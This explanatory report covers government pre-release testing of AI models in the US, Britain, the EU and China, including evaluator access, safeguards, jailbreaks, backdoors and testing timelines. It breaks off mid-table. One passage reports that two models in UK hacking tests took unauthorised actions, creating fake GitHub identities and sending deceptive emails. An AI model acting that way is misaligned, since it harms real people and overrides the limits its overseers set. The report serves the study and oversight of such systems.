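# Government testing of AI models before release, and whether coordinated release is good or bad

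## What is government pre-release evaluation and how did it begin?

In government pre-release evaluation, a public body tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer makes it generally available. Britain and the United States run the two oldest programmes. The British programme belongs to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American programme belongs to a Commerce Department centre that has had three names and is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both programmes grew out of voluntary agreements with developers, and neither body could at first forbid a release.

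In June 2026, an executive order expanded the American arrangement by inviting developers to show their strongest models to the government first, and then to selected "trusted partners", before general release. This report calls release in a sequence agreed with a government "coordinated release". It relies on testing, but it also determines who gets a powerful model and when.

### From training to release

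Governments officially defined the term "frontier model" at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The summit's declaration applies it to highly capable models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). Because this definition is relative, the set of frontier models changes with every major release. A government that wants to test them has to keep going back to the same few companies for each new model.

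The developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then refines it for particular kinds of work. Gains in ability increasingly come from this refinement, called post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international scientific review. During post-training, the developer also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters on user requests and monitoring of how people use the product. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* calls this layering defence-in-depth, which limits the damage when any single safeguard fails.

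Before release, the developer runs its own tests and usually writes a system card, a public report on the model's abilities, risks and test results. It then either offers the model as a service on computers it controls or publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A company can restrict or withdraw a service but can't recall weights that people have already copied, so testing a downloadable model is much more useful before release than afterwards.

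Outside evaluators usually test a model between post-training and general release. They receive a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. An earlier checkpoint gives the developer more time to act on the findings, but it may differ more from the model the public gets than a later one would.

### Testing, advising and stopping a release

News reports about governments "vetting" models often conflate testing, advising and blocking a release, which require quite different powers. Testing means measuring what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, which requires access to the model and skilled staff. Advising means telling the developer what to fix, though the developer may decline. Blocking a release requires either legal authority, like a drug regulator's, or enough influence over the company that it will comply with a request.

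The UK government set up its institute to test models rather than approve them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, said that it was not a regulator, would hold no responsibility for release decisions and would not aim to designate any system as "safe". This was partly because evaluations, the government conceded, may not find the limits of a model's abilities or give assurance that its safeguards work. A clean result therefore means only that the testers found nothing alarming with the methods and time they had.

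The same paper has the fullest early statement of why a government should do this work at all. Developers' own tests followed no common standard, and neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. Some questions also need secret knowledge: judging whether a model's advice on a weapon is dangerous may require facts that a state keeps classified. The UK government listed four areas for early tests:

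- abilities that could help malicious users, for example in cybercrime, biology or chemistry;
- effects on society, including bias and manipulation;
- the strength of safeguards and of the system's security;
- loss of control, such as a model deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The American institute also took on an advisory role. When it signed its first agreements with developers in 2024, it said it planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses the American institute, announced this in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The announcement does not require companies to follow the advice or wait for it.

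### The Bletchley promises

The British government announced a task force in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues estimate that the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers in 2024. All three institutes were technical bodies without regulatory powers, which Araujo and colleagues believe kept them small and fast and spared them some political trouble.

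On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met company executives to discuss testing. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the session agreed, records that participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, before and after deployment. Governments planned to build testing capacity and to share results where they safely could. The statement sets no terms of access, such as a deadline for handing over a model, a minimum testing period, or consequences for a company that does not hand one over.

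The press reported a firmer version of the promise. *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* reported that leading developers had agreed to work with governments to test new frontier models before release. British politicians came to interpret the promise the same way, and the difference between the two versions soon caused trouble.

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concern at suggestions, reported by Politico, that developers had kept unreleased models from the institute. In its press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee called on the next government to name any company that had refused access and to report the company's justification. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the committee as writing that the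 suggestions, "if true," would undermine the institute's mission. The committee also wanted to know which models the institute had tested before deployment, what it had found, whether developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had declined to make changes. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether the institute had tested all the promised models and received no response.

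That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed another set of voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking these commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information. The lawmakers could embarrass the company, but the commitments gave them no means of enforcement. A month later, Hersey (2025) observed in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rules required developers to share their models for evaluation.

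### The American route

The United States had started with something closer to a legal duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, public health or safety to give the government their safety test results before release. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry. It did not require developers to let government staff test the models.

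On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to NIST, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. These were the first agreements of their kind between the US government and the industry. They were a clear advance on the Bletchley statement because they committed named parties to a defined kind of access, although the parties could still withdraw whenever they wished.

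That November the institute brought in other parts of the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The tests call for knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons, and the Energy Department's laboratories have a great deal of expertise that NIST, as a measurement agency, mostly lacks.

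President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) reported. This ended the legal duty to report test results within 15 months of the order. The voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place, even though NIST had presented them as building on the order.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he suggested a break with the past, complaining that officials had for years used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the tasks listed there continued much of the institute's work. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might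 threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, including possible hidden backdoors, and to resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as more or less unchanged.

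The body got a third name in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By late November, its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, used the new name (CAISSI for short) and listed nearly the same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI". This report uses the older name, CAISI.

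### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities. In late June The Next Web (2026) still described Meta as conspicuously outside the arrangement, though a Meta spokesman expected the company to sign soon. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* had overlooked Meta when it concluded that every major American frontier developer was taking part.

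NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the agreements as covering evaluation before a model is public, assessment after deployment, and other research. Staff from across the government may take part and give regular feedback through the TRAINS group, which by then drew on more than ten agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations on Lutnick's list.

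Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators better measure what the models can do. If a model refuses to help write an attack on a computer network, the evaluator learns that the refusal training worked on that occasion, but not whether the model is able to help. A user who finds a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, might still get that help.

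CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The work is therefore routine by now, but NIST gave the number right after a sentence about pre-release tests, post-release tests and other research, so it can't be read as a count of pre-release tests alone. CAISI has also evaluated models that were already public, including one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The announcement doesn't name the models, describe any findings or mention a developer changing or delaying a product. British MPs had asked their government for almost the same details two years earlier.

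A day before the announcement, The New York Times had reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models before release. One option would have given oversight of the review to the National Security Agency, the National Cyber Director's office and the director of national intelligence, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). The White House was responding to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April because it feared the model's hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June, kept participation voluntary.

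### What people disagree about

Supporters of government testing argue that developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own models, because they also earn money by releasing them. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, said companies can't be left to "mark their own homework" in an interview that appeared in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Supporters also hope that officials will learn of a dangerous ability before criminals do, while the developer still has time to strengthen its safeguards.

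Some developers make a similar case. Microsoft argued in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that tests for national security risks need expertise that only government bodies and their partner agencies hold. The company has an interest in customers trusting its products, so its support for testing is weak evidence that the public benefits, but it does suggest that a large developer finds the burden of taking part acceptable.

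Some critics worry about regulatory capture, in which a public body's decisions come to favour the firms it oversees. An institute that needs a company's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. Araujo and colleagues report this concern and another, that voluntary cooperation may reduce support for effective regulation. They think transparency would help, and so would leaving regulation to other agencies. Others have the opposite concern, that safety work slows innovation and hinders competition with China, which is close to Lutnick's view in 2025.

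Complaints about secrecy grew during 2026. In August the White House said it would not publish its framework for vetting models, and Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would know the details. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that "we wouldn't know" if companies were building potentially harmful capabilities that governments then used. There is a real case for keeping some test material secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous, but that reason does not seem to apply to the rules of the process.

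Most of these objections would apply even if the government only tested and advised. Coordinated release also requires deciding who gets access. In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. Test results might justify such caution, but they don't determine which companies should be approved, how long those companies should keep their head start, or whether an allied government should wait with everyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that the question of who may use these models is quietly moving out of open politics.

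## What do governments ask of developers before release?

American and British officials ask for early access to models but rely on developers to agree. The European Union can demand information and access by law, and China requires a security assessment and a filing before a chatbot opens to the public. The American arrangement is the hardest to describe because the White House published the order behind it but kept secret the framework for carrying it out.

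### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult NIST, the parent body of CAISI, among other offices. CAISI, which signed the May agreements with developers, therefore has no leading role in the review.

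The departments first had to develop a classified benchmark to test models for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures no other danger, so a model that hacked poorly but gave expert help with a biological weapon would not count as covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The threshold is also classified, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Companies wanted to know early whether the models they were developing would be covered, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

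The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting other Pentagon officials, CISA, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director (the White House's cybersecurity chief). A developer can ask for this decision while the model is still in development. The order has no appeal procedure, and its final section rules out any right that a company could enforce in court.

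Once a model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The framework was supposed to set conditions for this access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, and how officials may use the model. The limits on use matter because the government is also a customer. Three days after signing the order, the president directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

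The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. An earlier section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. But the order has no criteria for choosing partners, no limit on their number, and no procedure for disagreements between the developer and the government.

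Finally, a clause states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It does not ban licensing or limit officials' powers under other laws, which the order's general provisions expressly preserve. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such steps make the framework voluntary in name only. Whether or not that is right, the clause gives companies little protection, because the government has other ways to stop a release.

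### Thirty days before which release?

Reporters often described the 30 days as running before a model's public release, as in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). In the order, the 30 days run before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner.

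This changes how long the public might wait. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October. The government could have access from 1 September, but the order sets no date by which the public must get the model, so the banks could have it to themselves for a week or six months. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government five days and still meet the order's terms.

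The first draft was more demanding, allowing up to 90 days of government access, while some in the industry wanted 14. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly warned that it would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. Politico also reported that the administration was split: Sacks favoured a light approach, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, and the White House chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary supported a voluntary first look.

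BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order: a much shorter access period and the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the order only a minor win for the industry, because the government would still set the standard for covered models and help choose the partners who get early access. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publicly welcomed the order.

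### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline, which was 1 August. The document is seven pages long, has the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and bears the date 31 July, according to a government index of withheld records that Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on White House meetings of 4 August. They gave Axios' *Scoop* (2026) these details:

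- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them once they are public.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.
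- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single agency.

At the meetings, officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, rather than early checkpoints.

The order makes no distinction between open and closed models, so the exclusion of open models does not come from it. The exclusion removes from review the models that a developer cannot recall, including many of the strongest Chinese systems. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those Chinese models. That is fair, since a voluntary American scheme could hardly bind a company in Beijing, but it is no reason to exempt American open models.

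The limit on employees' access is the least clear detail. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, suggests that it may restrict the developer's own staff from using the model during the review. If so, the framework would affect internal deployment (a company's use of its own unreleased model), which many earlier proposals for governing AI neglected.

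Companies at the meetings included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller companies also attended, but *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, but Semafor reported on the day of the briefing that the three companies had not seen the details. Both reports could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

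### Why the White House kept it secret, and who objected

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see the framework's details. The White House official who had confirmed that the framework was complete told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House declined to explain further and that no outsiders knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Officials nevertheless told companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor.

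Secrecy is especially awkward for a voluntary scheme, because companies can't easily decide whether to accept terms they haven't read. Semafor reported industry concern that companies that weren't at the briefing might not join for this reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

In August, a group of senators asked the administration for an unclassified account of its process and standards for restricting models, allowing for a classified annex. Their letter, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), gave the administration 30 days to answer. On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter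 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions, but warns that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and enable regulatory capture. The signatories included the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, made the most persistent request. On 7 August it asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

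*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first response was 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The group then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government still declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages.

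The government cited three grounds for withholding the framework itself: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations. The national security claim seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, because that exemption protects classified information and the official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been imprecise. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds, and the framework was still unpublished on 6 November.

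The index of withheld records lists 28 items, mostly emails, in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners they had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework for doing so. The government said it draws the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director. If that is how selection usually works, an organisation that isn't already a developer's customer may have little chance of early access, however much it needs to defend itself.

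### Gaps in the American arrangement

On 9 July, before the framework existed, the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, listed what the order left unsettled. The order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse that the order created to coordinate fixes for software flaws. The order also did not make clear which organisations should do the technical work, such as building the benchmark, or what resources they would have.

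The service said dangerous models could escape a useful review if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. It added that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. Companies that join may also face more probing questions about their models' design, training data, and the results of earlier attempts to break their safeguards.

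The reported framework addresses the risk of theft with storage rules and access logs. It also includes a definition of the models it covers, but the definition relies on undefined phrases like "state-of-the-art", so officials can include or exclude almost any leading closed model. Developers can still decline, and the exemption for open models creates the narrow coverage that the service had warned about.

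On 29 September, the president and six technology companies signed a separate one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls, audits, risk reviews and evaluations by third parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The president called this "self-policing". The law firm interpreted the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, because it relies on companies and their auditors instead of the government review the order had relied on.

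### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain has the least formal system of the three. UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to require testing, so Britain has no more power over developers than the American order provides. But UK AISI publishes some of its findings and has told the public far more than American evaluators have. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, as Nolan reported. The models had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards.

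The EU's AI Act sets legally binding rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026, a day after the American framework was due. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that a model will meet it, so the notice can arrive well before release. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

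The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a developer has complied. Article 91 lets the Commission demand technical documents and any other information it needs. If that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts. The office can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds a standard for what outside evaluators should see.

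Where necessary, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than anything in the American order, but they do not create a waiting period. A developer can launch a model in the EU that the AI Office has not tested, and the office might not evaluate it until a problem appears.

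China comes closest to requiring permission for release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any public chatbot. Older rules on algorithms allowed providers to file up to ten working days after starting a service, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has in practice treated the filing as a condition of public launch for generative AI.

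The provider does the assessment itself or hires another firm, then submits the results to the regulator. Under a technical standard of February 2024, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of the state, and goes on to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights.

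The Chinese assessment is compulsory, but its questions mainly concern a model's responses to users, so a model could pass and still be excellent at hacking. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't have to file a powerful model that they use only internally.

| | Who tests | When | Power over the developer | What the public sees |
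|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (order of June 2026) | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None under the order | The order, but not the framework, threshold or partners |
| Britain | UK AISI | Before or after release, by agreement | None | Some findings, at the institute's choice |
| European Union | The developer; the AI Office if it chooses | No fixed period before release | Demands for information and access, fines, restriction or recall | A list of systemic-risk models and developers' summaries of training data |
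| China | The provider or a firm it hires; the regulator reviews the results | Before public launch | Can prevent a lawful public launch | Names of services that have filed |

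## What do government evaluators actually see?

Government evaluators can usually send requests to an unreleased model and read its answers, often with some safeguards switched off, but they can rarely look inside the model. The government tests whose length developers have disclosed lasted about a week or less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. Plenty of one doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator who can only send requests will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), even after reading all of the training data.

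### Access to the model

An evaluator without access before release has to test the public product. Its refusals and filters hide much of what the model can do, and usage limits may keep the evaluator from repeating tests often enough to get reliable results. By then, any harm may already have begun.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send requests to a model before release and read the outputs, but not examine the model's internals. It can also include several checkpoints, a "helpful-only" version without refusal training, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. With this access, a single success can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failed attempts can't prove that it is unable to. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, and the result depends on elicitation, the evaluator's skill at drawing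 out what the model can do.

A model's chain of thought may show whether it failed at a task or chose not to do it, but only if people can follow the reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5's reasoning was clearly harder to follow than that of three earlier Claude models.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, which may include the probability that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To measure how often a model starts its answer by agreeing to a harmful request, an evaluator with black-box access has to ask many times and count. The probabilities give a good estimate from far fewer runs. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the evaluator's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that refusal training had hidden,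 so it gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could get from the model.

White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change everything, including the signals that pass through the network, the way each part affects the output, and the filters around the model. They can look for internal signs of deception, or alter the signals and watch how the behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from models with downloadable weights. As of January 2026, they had found no case of an outside evaluator trying such access on a closed model.

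British and American government testers have had some grey-box access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. The companies also shared the classifiers' scores, details of their design and a record of known weaknesses. In 2026 UK AISI could see Mythos 5's full chain of thought and token probabilities that Anthropic does not offer to the public.

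### Why evaluators need a version without safeguards

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which has extra filters against hacking and biological misuse, and a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has the relevant filters lifted. When Fable 5's filters catch a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would therefore spend much of a hacking test measuring Opus 4.8.

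That would have been a serious mistake. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anyone who got around the filters or stole the weights would have the stronger model.

The version without safeguards doesn't reliably show what an ordinary user can do, however, so evaluators also need the version with them. UK AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking ability, then attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's filters to see how well they held up.

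### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of useful information. The first is about training data. A list of the topics the developer included or removed helps an evaluator decide where to look. If the developer says it removed papers on dangerous viruses, for instance, the evaluator can check whether the model knows their contents anyway. With figures on how much dangerous material got past the filters, the evaluator can run a more precise test.

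Evaluators also need to know what standing instructions, tools and "scaffold" the developer will deploy the model with. A scaffold is the software that lets a model work through a long task in steps, and it can greatly change what the model achieves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of speeding up computer code in which the model did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. An outsider who didn't know about the better scaffold would have underestimated the model, however many times they ran the test.

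A developer's own test results can be very useful to an evaluator or nearly useless, depending on how much detail the developer shares. At the low end, the developer says only that its findings don't contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. If the developer describes its methods and sample sizes, the evaluator can judge how much weight the results deserve. The evaluator can tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test only with full reports and transcripts.

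Finally, evaluators can use information about a model's safeguards. A list of the safeguards shows them what to attack. Error rates and design details show where the gaps are likely to be, and direct access to the filters lets evaluators test them separately from the model.

An evaluator with good information can learn a lot about a model with little direct testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes an assessment by METR of how far the model could automate AI research. METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member) and on background knowledge of earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own. This approach is efficient, but its conclusions can only be as reliable as the developer's data. METR also said it wasn't trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with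 its own safety thresholds.

### Time, and how much of it evaluators get

In one to three weeks, evaluators can generally run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. This is a useful comparison for CAISI's and UK AISI's own agreements, though the Code doesn't set their terms.

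System cards sometimes disclose how long outside testers had to test a model. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these passages with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The table adds later releases and includes some private testers for comparison.

| Model and release | Tester | Access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks, with three weeks of testing | miclchen |
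| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | From seven days before launch | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least two or three days of attacks on the model | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Anthropic |
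| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days | miclchen |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (filters only) | UK AISI | Total not stated; interim results after a few hours and about two more days | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | Ticong (below) |

UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the period in the Code. It got access to Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, but Charnock and colleagues put its actual testing time at less than a week. UK AISI described "a compressed testing window" for Fable 5's filters and was still testing them when the model came out.

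These figures cover only tests whose length someone disclosed, so they may not be typical. All the government entries concern Anthropic's models, perhaps only because Anthropic discloses more than its competitors. Anthropic also reported hacking exercises by UK AISI on Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

The experience of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is the clearest sign that short testing windows do damage. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. A government body in the same position may feel more pressure to report something.

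Executive Order 14409 could lead to longer tests. Its maximum of 30 days is about 21 business days, which is close to the European minimum. But under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can also refuse access entirely. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, and that this concerned the British government, according to people familiar with the matter.

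### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | The model | Information | Time | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
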